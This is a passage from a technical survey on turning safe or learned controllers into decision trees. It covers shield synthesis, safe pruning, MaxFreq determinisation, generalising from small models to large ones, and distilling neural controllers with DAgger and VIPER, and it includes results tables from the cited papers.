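|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | angle and radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 4,913 → 544 |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 940 → 49 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 99 → 32 |

The first two changes of variables required some knowledge of physics. For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable conserved quantity, so they estimated the shape of the boundaries. They ran only three rounds of elimination on a grid too coarse to produce a shield, which left a curved band of surviving cells. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the band and replaced angular velocity with the distance above or below that curve, which flattened the band. Finally, they computed the shield from scratch in the new variables. They had not yet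 turned this into a general method.

Unlike CAAP, a change of variables produces a different shield, and neither the old nor the new shield is strictly more permissive. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the two shields looked similar when plotted. The new shields did not make the learned controllers worse. The ball's controller had a cost of 36.6 under the energy-based shield and 37.6 under the original one.

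### How safe the shield is

CAAP preserves the shield exactly, including any errors from sampling. If the simulator is accurate, every recorded transition is real, but a transition that sampling missed can make a dangerous action look safe. UPPAAL therefore describes Coshy's output as an approximation of a safety strategy.

Using an earlier version of the method, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues measured how much the number of samples affects safety in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023). With cells 0.02 wide, the ball's shield let through an unsafe run when they used two sample values per variable, but none in a million runs with random actions when they used four. They chose random actions because a trained controller may avoid danger by itself and hardly test the shield.

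For the boost converter on a coarse grid, two sample values per variable gave a shield that passed the same test. With three, the extra transitions led the elimination to remove the initial state, leaving no usable shield. The first shield therefore existed only because the sampling had missed those transitions, though the simulations revealed no harm.

Instead of sampling, the tool JuliaReach can compute a set of next states that is certain to include every possible one, so the resulting shield is guaranteed to be safe if the model is right. For the ball, this took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling on the same grid. The two shields were largely the same, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach ran for more than 24 hours and then classed the initial state as unsafe.

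Coshy also handles randomness less systematically than the 2023 version, which took evenly spaced samples across the range of random outcomes or used the worst case. Coshy draws outcomes at random because it proved difficult to automatically detect every source of randomness in a UPPAAL model. Coshy can therefore miss rare events even when the sample states are close together.

For all four models in the Coshy experiments, Brorholt and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under the shield and found no unsafe ones. This gives 99% confidence that at least 99.947% of runs are safe (they print 99.47% in one place, apparently by mistake). But a run of the ball lasts only two minutes. If we treat a day of continuous operation as 720 independent runs, a failure rate just under the upper bound of 0.053% would mean a 32% chance of at least one failure per day. The bound is inversely proportional to the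 number of runs, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 5.3 million runs without a failure.

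## Learning a tree from a table of decisions

CAAP merges grid cells into boxes and then builds a tree from the boxes. Most other converters build the tree directly from a table that lists an action for each state. They choose the tree's tests one at a time, using algorithms that statisticians and machine learning researchers developed in the 1980s to sort data into classes. Here the states are the data and the actions are the classes.

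### Growing the tree

The basic algorithm is recursive:

1. If all the rows have the same action, make a leaf with that action and stop.
2. Otherwise, score every candidate test and put the best one in an inner node.
3. Divide the rows according to the test and repeat the process on each part.

The algorithm can try every axis-aligned test because a variable with 200 different values in the table can be split in only 199 places.

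The usual score uses entropy, a measure of how mixed the actions in a set of rows are:

H = − Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of rows with action a. H is 0 if all the rows have the same action and 1 if they are split evenly between two actions. For each test, the algorithm computes H for the two parts and averages the two values, weighted by the number of rows in each part. It then picks the test with the lowest average.

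For the robot that drives towards an obstacle, three of the six cells are labelled "brake" and three "go", so their entropy is 1. The test d < 4 puts three "brake" cells and one "go" cell on one side, with an entropy of 0.81, and two "go" cells on the other, with an entropy of 0. The weighted average is (4/6) × 0.81 + (2/6) × 0 = 0.54. The test d < 2 also scores 0.54, while v < 1 leaves a two-to-one mixture on both sides and scores 0.92. The algorithm therefore starts with one of the two distance tests, and either one leads to a tree with the minimum of seven nodes.

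The weighting matters because an unweighted sum of the two entropies, which Ashok and colleagues use as the score in *dtControl*, can favour tests that split off a single row. One row always has an entropy of 0. With 50 rows for each of two actions, splitting off one row gives a sum of about 1.0. A test that puts 85% of each action on its own side is much more useful, but the score ranks it lower because its sum is 1.22.

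Sometimes no test improves the score. Suppose the robot should go if x and y are both 0 or both 1, and brake otherwise. Any single test leaves one "go" and one "brake" on each side, so the entropy stays at 1. An ordinary learner might stop here. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees with Linear Classifiers* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2019) switches to a second formula in such cases. This formula always gives some test a positive score, so the tree keeps growing.

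The algorithm never revisits a test, so the tree can be larger than necessary. This avoids the search for the smallest tree, a problem Hyafil and Rivest proved NP-complete in 1976. Some tables have no small tree. If every state needs a different action, the tree has one leaf per row and nearly twice as many nodes as the table has rows.

### Growing until no row is wrong

If an ordinary learner stops splitting early, it labels each leaf with the most common action in it. This is dangerous for a controller with a safety guarantee. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues consider a leaf with ten states, eight of which allow a certain action. A majority vote would approve the action for all ten, and it could cause a crash in the other two. They therefore let a leaf offer only "pure" actions, which every state in the leaf allows. To copy the controller exactly, they keep splitting until all the states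 in each leaf allow the same actions.

### Choosing among the allowed actions

The simplest way to handle a permissive controller is to treat each set of allowed actions as a separate class, but n actions can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets. The learner then has to separate states labelled {brake} from states labelled {brake, coast}, even though braking is allowed in all of them. Determinising the controller to brake in both groups of states lets one leaf cover them.

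For a pure safety property, the controller can take any allowed action and keep the guarantee, because each one leads only to states where a safe action still exists. This is not true for reaching a goal, because an action that is harmless once can prevent the robot from ever getting there if the controller keeps choosing it.

*1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this happens. A system has to pass through a series of blocks, each with two positions. At the first position, action a moves forward and action b does nothing. At the second, a moves back and b leaves the block. None of these actions reduces the best achievable chance of reaching the goal, because the system can always make up for a wasted step. A controller that allows every action with the best value would therefore allow both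 actions at both positions.

A learner built to find small trees would then return a single leaf. If the leaf is labelled b, the system stays at the first position forever. If it is labelled a, the system moves back and forth forever. The correct tree needs one test to choose a at the first position and b at the second.

In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok and colleagues warn of this danger and recommend ensuring during synthesis that every allowed action makes progress towards the target. For example, the synthesis software could rank the states by their distance from the target and keep only actions with some chance of moving to a lower rank. Choosing between a and b at random would also get the system out of each block eventually, though it would waste time.

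Determinisation can also ruin performance while preserving safety. The smallest tree for the cruise control has three nodes and makes the car slow down until it reaches its minimum speed. The car never hits the one in front, but it doesn't follow it either.

### Safe pruning

*SOS* describes Stratego+, an extension of UPPAAL Stratego that was an early attempt to control this trade-off. Its main test case is the cruise control. The controlled car can accelerate or decelerate at 2 m/s² or hold its speed. It must stay at least 5 metres behind the car in front and should otherwise follow as closely as possible.

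Stratego's output has almost 6 million entries, of which only 304,752 involve a decision. Sample lines in the slides by Ashok and colleagues show that each entry gives the state of both cars, including distance, speeds and accelerations, followed by the allowed actions or the word "Wait".

The exact tree, with its 2,713 nodes, copies an optimised controller that has one action per state, which leaves no room for safe simplification. To get a smaller tree, Ashok and colleagues go back a step, to the permissive safe controller that Stratego computes before optimising. They learn a tree whose leaves hold sets of actions and shrink it in two ways:

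- They stop splitting nodes that contain fewer than k states, as long as every leaf still has at least one pure action.
- They apply p rounds of safe pruning. Each round looks for pairs of leaves with the same parent and at least one action in common, and replaces the parent with a single leaf that keeps only the common actions. A leaf that allows only deceleration and a sibling that allows deceleration or holding speed become one leaf that allows only deceleration.

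Both methods only ever remove actions, so the smaller tree is safe without a new proof. Safe pruning promises nothing about performance. Stratego therefore optimises the controller again within the smaller set of allowed actions, and Stratego+ converts the result exactly. These are some of the results for the cruise control, where a lower total distance is better:

| Minimum split size k | Pruning rounds p | Tree nodes | Total distance to the car in front |
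|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,929 | 3,030 |
| 90 | 1 | 1,323 | 3,741 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,131 | 14,039 |

Ashok and colleagues single out the fourth row, giving its size as 1,247 nodes in their introduction. It has less than half the nodes of the exact tree, but the distance is 60% greater. The third row seems a better compromise, with 74 more nodes and a distance only 42% above the original. Removing another 118 nodes from the fourth row's tree more than triples the distance, presumably because pruning has removed an action that the car needs to catch up. The number of nodes doesn't predict this jump, so each pruned tree needs its own simulation.

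For a heating system with two rooms, pruning did not increase the controller's cost at first. The unpruned tree had 543 nodes and a cost of 2,096, while a pruned tree with 265 nodes had a cost of 2,071. Ashok and colleagues suggest that the cost fell because Stratego learns faster with fewer actions to explore. The difference is small enough that it could be noise from the learning process, but even then, about half of the tree was unnecessary.

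The exact trees were also smaller than BDDs. Over 40 attempts with different variable orders, the median BDD had 4,728 nodes for the cruise control and 20,214 for the two rooms. The tree for the two rooms had 487. For a system of two water tanks, the tree was a single leaf because one action is always right. The BDDs for that system had at least 65 nodes because they also had to specify what happens for combinations of values that never occur.

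Merging identical parts of a tree, as BDDs do, can save a bit more than Ashok and colleagues expected. They argued that it would save little because branches with different tests rarely contain identical parts. The hybrid diagrams of Chakraborty and colleagues, which merge such parts, later matched or beat trees in half of their test cases.

### Determinising during learning

Safe pruning starts at the leaves, so it rarely reaches the tests near the root, and it requires building the large tree first. An alternative is to pick one action per state before learning, such as the one that uses the least energy, but this selection doesn't take into account the tree that will result.

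Ashok and colleagues introduced a method between the two in *dtControl*, called MaxFreq. At each node, the software counts how many of the remaining states allow each action. It temporarily assigns to each state its most widely allowed action, finds the best test for those labels, and divides the states. It then counts again in each part. They tried it on the eight permissive controllers among their ten case studies, and in five of them the tree had fewer than ten tests. These are some of the results, in nodes, using only axis-aligned tests for the trees:

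| Controller | States | All allowed actions | Random choice | MaxFreq | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 253 | 531 | 11 | 409 |
| Heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 42,155 | 7 | 1,012 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 382,737 | 3 | 1,815 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | over 3 hours | 43,195 | 10,574 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | over 3 hours | 195 | did not finish |

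As the column for random choice shows, picking an allowed action at random for each state of the cruise control gives a tree with 382,737 nodes, almost 400 times as many as keeping all the allowed actions. This controller is as safe as the one with three nodes. Random choices destroy any pattern in the table, so determinisation shrinks a tree only if neighbouring states get the same action.

BDDs were usually about as large as the trees that kept all the allowed actions, though some were smaller or larger. For the truck with a trailer, the BDD was a quarter of the size of even the MaxFreq tree.

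MaxFreq can still choose poor labels because it fixes them before evaluating any tests. Ashok and colleagues give an example in *dtControl 2.0* with six states in two columns. The states in the left column allow a, those in the right column allow b, and the upper four also allow c. Action c is the most common, so MaxFreq assigns it to the upper four states, and the tree needs two tests. A single test separating the columns would have been enough.

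The new version scores each test with a form of entropy that treats every action separately, so states that share an action count as similar even if their full sets of actions differ. With this score, the algorithm finds the single test. It reduced the helicopter tree from 221 nodes to 123 and the truck tree from 42,561 to 31,499, though a BDD for the truck with one action per state needed only 18,186 nodes.

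### Tests that combine variables

Many decisions depend on how two variables compare. Ashok and colleagues' paper on linear classifiers gives an example with two queues of requests. Queue A holds up to two requests and queue B up to three. The controller serves B if B is longer, waits if both are empty, and serves A otherwise.

An axis-aligned tree for this rule needs at least 11 nodes because it has to represent the boundary separately for each length of queue A. If a test can compare the lengths of the two queues, five nodes are enough: a test for whether B is longer than A, a test for whether A is empty, and three leaves. The first test is called linear, or oblique, because it compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant.

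The weights are hard to find because there are infinitely many possibilities. *dtControl* uses standard classifiers such as logistic regression. For each action, it fits a line (or a plane, with more variables) that separates the states with that action from the rest as well as possible, then uses the line whose split has the lowest entropy as the test. This cut the ten-room heating tree from 17,297 nodes to 147 while keeping all the allowed actions. It only cut the cruise control tree from 987 nodes to 783, probably because braking distance grows with the square of speed, which makes the boundary curved.

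Algebraic tests can follow curved boundaries because they allow any formula. *SOS* already contained a hand-made tree with 25 nodes for the cruise control. The tree tests whether the gap would stay above 5 metres if our car accelerated for one second and then braked, while the car in front braked as hard as it could from the start. If so, our car accelerates. If not, the tree repeats the test for holding speed, and if that fails too, our car decelerates.

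No software could try every formula, so *dtControl 2.0* asks an expert for help. The expert can enter a template such as

d + (v₁ − v₂) · c₀ > c₁

where d is the distance, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two cars, and c₀ and c₁ are unknown constants. The tool fits c₀ to the data and tries each value of c₁ from a list that the expert supplies. The expert can also choose tests by hand, see each one's score immediately, and rebuild a single branch without touching the rest. To keep trees readable, the expert can give complicated tests a lower priority. With a priority of ½, a linear test has to score twice as well as an axis-aligned one to win.

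The 2021 version also handles variables whose values have no natural order. If red is coded as 0, blue as 1 and green as 2, no single threshold separates red and green from blue, so the tool lets a node branch on the values themselves.

Ashok and colleagues tried the new version on 19 controllers from probabilistic model checkers. The tree was smaller than both the controller's table and the BDD for 14 of them according to the paper's results table, though the count given in the text is 13. One tree had 1,543 nodes, for a controller with 104,892 states and a BDD of 43,165 nodes. Another tree was larger than the table it replaced, with 2,401 nodes for 1,921 states.

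These controllers came from Storm, which exports only one action per state, so determinisation could not help. Ashok and colleagues expected permissive versions to give smaller trees, and Kinská and colleagues later built their converter around such versions.

### Tables with gaps

The tables so far have covered every state in which the controller may have to act. If the model is too large to solve, the only available table may come from simulation, and such a table lists only the states that occurred in the simulated runs.

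Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, worked with such tables for an open-pit mine, where a dispatcher sends trucks between shovels and dumping sites to move as much material as possible in a shift. They obtained controllers by Q-learning and by lightweight strategy sampling. In the sampling method, each controller is a 32-bit number, and a hash function turns this number and the current state into the index of one of the available actions. The method draws, say, 1,000 controllers at random, simulates them all and drops the worse half. It then repeats the simulation and halving, with more runs per controller each round, until one is left.

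A mine operator cannot learn how a controller behaves from a 32-bit number. Budde and colleagues therefore simulate the winning controller, record each state that occurs along with the chosen action, remove duplicates and pass the table to dtControl.

The trees were hardly smaller than the tables, probably because the hash function gives similar states unrelated actions, much like the random choices for the cruise control. Limiting the variables a tree could use reduced its size far more. For a small mine with one shovel and two dumping sites, the tree had 269 nodes when it could use every variable, including a program counter that should have been irrelevant. With a few selected variables, it had three nodes and sent every loaded truck to the nearest site.

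Q-learning did worse than sampling and barely better than choosing at random. With three million training runs, it ran out of memory on all the large mines. In several runs that aimed to minimise the load, it learned nothing about the relevant states, so the resulting table was empty.

Gaps in the table make trees smaller, but a smaller tree can choose the wrong action in the missing states. Suppose the simulations never included the robot moving slowly close to the obstacle. The table then lacks the row for d < 2 and v < 1, where the right action is to brake. The algorithm produces a tree with five nodes instead of seven, and the tree is correct on all the remaining rows. But in the missing state its action is "go", an extrapolation from the nearest slow states in the table.

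One check is to run the finished tree in new simulations and count how often it reaches a state missing from the table. The original runs can't provide this figure because the table contains every state they visited. A real robot may reach such states more often than the simulations suggest, since wear, wind or a wrong model can take it off its usual path.

### From small models to large ones

Azeem and colleagues deliberately rely on this guessing. Many large models are scaled-up versions of small ones, with more participants or a longer time limit. The researchers solve one or two small versions with Storm, put the optimal actions for all reachable states into one table, and learn an axis-aligned tree from it. They then use the tree as the controller for a version that may be too large to solve.

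In the blocks example, the table for a single block has three rows. The tree learned from it has one test and is optimal for any number of blocks.

Pooling the tables creates two complications. First, the same action number can mean different things in different tables. With three diners, action 3 might mean that the first one eats, but with four it might mean that the fourth one thinks. Azeem and colleagues therefore give every action a unique name. Second, the same state can have different actions in different versions. No test can separate identical states, so the leaf takes the most common action. The objection to majority votes in safe controllers is weaker here because the method offers no guarantee for the larger model anyway.

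They compared the trees' results with the optimal values, where Storm could compute them, for 21 combinations of model, objective and scaled parameter. The trees were close to optimal in 13. One of these was the dining philosophers, a standard coordination problem in which neighbours share forks and each needs two to eat. Storm could not solve the version with 34 philosophers within an hour. A tree learned from the version with four reached the goal there with probability 1, compared with 0.49 for strategy sampling.

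The failures have understandable causes:

- **New variables matter.** In a network where stations share one channel, the aim was for all of them to send their messages without a collision. The tree had learned from two and three stations, so it had no tests for any others. With five stations it succeeded with probability 0.05, when 0.70 was possible and random controllers reached 0.24. It managed only 0.52 against 0.86 with three stations, which suggests that pooling the tables did some damage as well.
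- **The task changes with time.** Knowing how Pac-Man can avoid the ghosts for a few steps does not help him survive for longer. With a limit of 25 steps, the tree crashed with probability 0.87, compared with 0.55 for the best controller. With 200 steps it was almost certain to crash, while the best controller stayed at 0.55.
- **The probabilities change.** In a model of Mars rovers, the best action depends on a probability that is not part of the state, so the tree can't test it. As that probability rose, the best achievable value went from 0.20 to 0.67, while the tree stayed at 0.20.

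Such failures are at least detectable. Once the tree fixes every action, only the random transitions remain, and computing that system's value is much easier than finding the best controller. If even that is too slow, simulation can estimate the value. When the aim is to maximise a probability, the tree's exact value is also a lower bound on the best controller's value. For models too large to solve, how far the tree falls short of the best controller remains unknown.

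## Learning a tree by querying a neural controller

A neural controller has no table to convert, and its states usually include continuous readings, so they cannot all be listed. The exact methods do not apply either, because the controller's Q-functions are not constant on boxes. But a converter can feed any state into the network and read off an action, often along with a Q-value for every action. It can therefore choose its own training data, and the quality of the tree depends largely on which states it chooses.

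### Drifting off the network's path

The obvious method is to run the network in simulation, record each state with the action taken there, and fit a tree to the record. However, the tree's errors compound when it controls the robot by itself. Eventually it picks a wrong action, which takes the robot slightly off the network's usual path. The record contains few states like this, so the tree's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the robot drifts further.

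*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a copy's mistakes can compound. If the copy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states on the expert's runs, and each step costs at most 1, its extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε. This is because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can affect up to T steps. For example, if a tree agrees with the network in 99% of the states on the network's runs, but picks only wrong actions after its first mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes on average in a 100-step run. It would average one if it recovered immediately after each mistake.

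Collecting more of the same data does not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller on laps steered by a person. Training on extra laps did not reduce how often the controller fell off the track, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck right next to an obstacle, a situation missing from its training data.

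### Labelling the tree's own states

The solution of Ross and colleagues is to train the copy on the states that it reaches itself. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". With a network as the expert and a tree as the copy, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the results to the data.
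4. Fit a new tree to all the data collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart controller never fell off the track. DAgger suits neural controllers particularly well because a network can label thousands of states with very little computation, whereas a person would have to label them by hand.

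Early copies can be so poor that they produce mostly useless data. Mario, for example, spent much of the first rounds stuck in one place. Ross and colleagues tried letting the expert choose some of the actions, halving its share each round, but this raised the average distance only from 2,980 to 3,030 on levels about 4,250 long. On a real robot, half-trained trees could also cause damage, which is a good reason to run DAgger in simulation.

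If the final copy is wrong in a share ε of the states on its own runs, its extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

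### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Basic DAgger treats all mistakes alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. It amounts to a corridor with a prize of, say, 30 down a side passage near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The best controller goes left and turns into the passage. A controller that always goes left makes only one mistake, at the turning, but gets nothing. One that always goes right disagrees with the best controller almost everywhere but gets only half a point less. Choosing between these two by fidelity, meaning how often each agrees with the best controller, would select the one that always goes left.

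Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore measures the loss in value:

loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)

V(s) is the value of following the network from state s, and Q is the network's Q-function. The loss is zero where the tree and the network agree and small where the tree's action is nearly as good as the network's.

VIPER fits its trees with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm that, as used here, only distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. Bastani and colleagues left CART unchanged and altered the data instead. They draw states for training with a probability proportional to

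w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

which is the gap between the network's action and the worst one. In the go/brake example, this gap is 10 for a fast robot close to the obstacle and 0.5 for a slow one, so VIPER would draw the fast state 20 times as often. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree several times, or the network in the first round, and label every state with the network's action.
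2. Add these states to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, using the weights w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER compares all the trees by cross-validation and returns the best, which need not be the latest.

The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree would never pick it. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50. The gap between the best and worst is 60, so VIPER draws this state often, although choosing the second action instead of the first lowers the expected return by only 0.1. CART also counts that mistake as equal to choosing the third action. A small tree may therefore waste tests on distinguishing the first two actions.

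### How much performance the tree can lose

VIPER's loss accounts exactly for the difference in performance between the network and any tree, however the tree was trained. Consider a run of T steps, and let Wₜ be the expected total reward if the tree controls the first t steps and the network controls the rest. W₀ is then the network's value and W_T is the tree's. Wₜ and Wₜ₊₁ differ only in which controller chooses the action in the state sₜ, which the robot has reached under the tree. If V and Q count only the rewards still to come in the run,

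Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁ = E[ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, tree's action) ]

Adding these differences from t = 0 to T − 1 cancels all the intermediate terms:

network's value − tree's value = T × average loss per step

With discounting, the loss at step t counts only γᵗ times as much. If no decision of the tree is worse than the network's by more than δ, then

network's value − tree's value ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

If each of a tree's decisions loses at most 0.1, its total loss is at most 10 when γ = 0.99. The five-node tree in the go/brake example loses up to 0.5 per decision, so its limit is 5 when γ = 0.9. These bounds are pessimistic because they assume the largest loss at every step.

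The first formula averages over states on the tree's own runs. A low average on the network's runs guarantees little, since the tree may drift into other states. The second bound requires δ to hold in every state the tree can reach, which sampling cannot establish. Simulating both controllers and comparing their rewards is a simpler way to estimate the total loss. The first formula is more useful for locating the source of the loss, since adding up the losses at each leaf shows which leaves need another test.

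Bastani and colleagues also prove that a related algorithm finds a low-loss controller after enough rounds, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. VIPER is a heuristic, so its trees need testing.

The loss can also be negative. If the network is not optimal, the tree's action may be better than the network's, so the tree can outperform the network.

### When the Q-values are wrong

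The formulas above assume exact Q-values, but a network only provides estimates. Suppose each estimate is off by at most η. An action that looks δ worse than the network's may then be δ + 2η worse, because one value may be too low and the other too high. The bound becomes

(δ + 2η)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the possible loss rises from 10 to 30.

The effect on VIPER's trees is often milder, because the Q-values only set the weights, while the labels are the network's actions. A tree large enough to fit every label can ignore the weights, but a small tree has to misclassify some states, and bad weights can make those the important ones. The most harmful error makes a dangerous state look unimportant, because resampling then almost removes that state from the data.

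A network that picks the action with the highest Q-value may also supply wrong labels, and querying it more does not correct them. DAgger makes wrong labels more likely because it queries the network in states that the network would have avoided and may rarely have seen in training.

Many networks output action probabilities instead of Q-values, so VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability. This substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value. For a network trained in another way, the logarithm may reflect only how strongly the network favors an action, not how much the choice matters. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 to two harmless actions, the gap between their logarithms is 6.9. If it assigns 0.6 and 0.4 at the edge of a cliff, the gap is only 0.4, so VIPER draws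 the harmless state 17 times as often.

With a simulator, one can estimate the Q-values by taking each action once in a given state, letting the network continue, and averaging the returns over many runs. This is slow, but it measures the controller's real performance in the simulator. Simulated reward is also a sensible way to choose the final tree, because it does not depend on the network's estimates.

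### VIPER's results

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on tasks that were standard in 2018, including balancing a pole on a moving cart (cart-pole), playing a simplified version of Atari Pong with a wall in place of the opponent (toy Pong), and controlling a simulated running robot (half-cheetah).

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
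| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The Atari network took screen images as input, while the tree used seven numbers extracted from them, such as the ball's position and velocity. A network can therefore label data for a tree with different inputs, as long as both sets of inputs describe the same situation. The half-cheetah network was much harder to compress. Even with almost 10,000 nodes, the tree scored 4% less than the network.

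On Atari Pong, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger to reach the same score. A score of 20 took VIPER 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. A perfect 21 took VIPER 769 nodes, about six times as many as a 20, and DAgger 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER did better because it concentrates on the critical states. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

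### Trees of actions and trees of values

VIPER produces one tree with an action at each leaf. Alternatively, one can fit a regression tree, which predicts a number, to each action's Q-values. At run time, the robot evaluates all the trees and takes the action with the highest prediction. This keeps information that a tree of actions discards, namely how the actions rank and how far apart their values are. But the regression trees have to approximate the Q-values even in large regions where the same action is always best.

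*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to copy deep Q-networks. A linear model U-tree (LMUT) has axis-aligned tests, but each leaf contains a linear formula in the state variables instead of a constant. The learning algorithm first adjusts the formula in a leaf and splits the leaf only if the adjustment brings too little improvement. It picks the split that leaves the least variance in the Q-values on the two sides.

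They tried two sources of data. One was every state from the network's training, labelled with the finished network's Q-values. The other was a set of new runs, in which the finished network labelled the states and its own actions gradually replaced random ones. These are the results for mountain car, where a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a run ends after 200 steps.

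| Model | Leaves | Mean error in Q-values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 1,772 | 0.28 | −157 |
| M5, constant leaves | 780 | 0.27 | −200 |
| M5, linear leaves | 240 | 0.18 | −179 |
| LMUT, training record | 621 | 0.47 | −155 |
| LMUT, new runs | 453 | 0.48 | −150 |
| Original network | – | – | −126 |

M5 is another algorithm for learning regression trees. With linear leaves, it had the most accurate Q-values but drove worse than the LMUTs, even though their errors were more than twice as large. With constant leaves, it had the second-lowest error but never got up the hill. Liu and colleagues explain that the training record contains many poor decisions from early in training, and that CART and M5 fit all of it equally well, whereas LMUT gives more weight to recent data, which come from a better controller.

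Small errors in the predicted Q-values can also matter more than their average suggests, because they can change which action ranks highest. In cart-pole, one wrong push usually makes little difference because the next push can correct it, so the Q-values of the two actions are probably close in most states. The LMUT trained on new runs had a mean error of 14, which could easily reverse the order of the two actions. It had 416 leaves and scored 148, while its network scored 176. VIPER's three-node tree scored 200 on a similar task. The networks and the exact tasks differed, but a gap this wide suggests that learning where the best action changes is much easier than learning the values themselves.

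Overlaying or grafting regression trees with constant leaves can produce a single tree of actions. This method is not exact for LMUTs because the boundary between two linear formulas is usually slanted.

Board games such as chess have thousands of possible moves, too many for one tree to distinguish at its leaves or for each move to have its own tree. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a single tree that takes a position and a possible move as input. The program runs the tree once for every legal move and compares the outputs. The original controllers were linear formulas trained by self-play, with up to 852 features describing local patterns, such as whether a move completes a line of stones.

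Soemers and colleagues compared several kinds of output in 43 games. The most direct was a logit, a number whose exponential gives the move's relative probability. People cannot interpret one move's logit without the logits of the other moves, so they also tried labels such as "among the best 25% of moves". Simpler outputs generally made the trees play worse and did not always help people understand them. For example, a tree with one test for Hex put almost every move in the middle group, with a probability of 0.98 if the test's pattern matched and 0.93 if it did not.

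The small trees were more successful as guides for a search program. With one second per move, a search guided by logit trees of depth 3 won 70% of its games on average against the same search without guidance. The search won only 58% when the full controller guided it, probably because checking hundreds of features left less time for searching.

### Slanted tests

Slanted boundaries are a problem for trees learned from a network, as they are for trees learned from a table. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023) compares axis-aligned trees with oblique ones, whose tests use weighted sums of variables, on seven control tasks. It also compares training on the network's own runs with an iterative method close to DAgger, in which the best tree so far generates new states and the network labels them. Every method used 30,000 samples. The table gives the smallest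 tree depth, up to 10, that solved each task.

| Task | Axis-aligned, network's runs | Axis-aligned, iterative | Oblique, network's runs | Oblique, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | >10 | >10 | >10 | 7 |
| Lunar lander | >10 | >10 | >10 | 2 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
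| Pendulum | >10 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

For axis-aligned trees, iterative training changed the result only for the pendulum. A good network quickly swings the pendulum up and keeps it upright, so its runs contain few other situations. Oblique tests also did not help much when the tree was trained only on the network's runs. The large gains came from combining oblique tests with iterative training, most clearly for the lunar lander. The lunar lander tree has only three tests, but it is still hard to read because each test adds up eight weighted quantities, including positions, speeds and an angle.

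A third method queried the network at random points in a box around the states the network had visited. The resulting tree solved the lunar lander at depth 2 but failed on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, at every depth. On mountain car, the tree needed a depth of 5 because the method sampled a region that the network never entered, where some of the labels were wrong. Random queries cover more states than the network's own runs, but the network's outputs in those extra states may be useless.

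The iteratively trained oblique trees scored higher than their networks in six of the seven tasks. For mountain car, a plot of the network's decisions shows a needlessly complicated pattern, which a small tree replaces with a simpler rule. Part of the trees' advantage may come from the procedure building ten oblique trees each time and keeping the one with the highest simulated score.

### Forests and single trees

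A forest, a set of trees that decide together, usually copies a network more closely than a single tree does. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) measured the difference for a taxi that collects passengers on a 10-by-10 grid, a task with about 100 million states when there are three passengers. They trained all the trees on the network's own runs, without DAgger.

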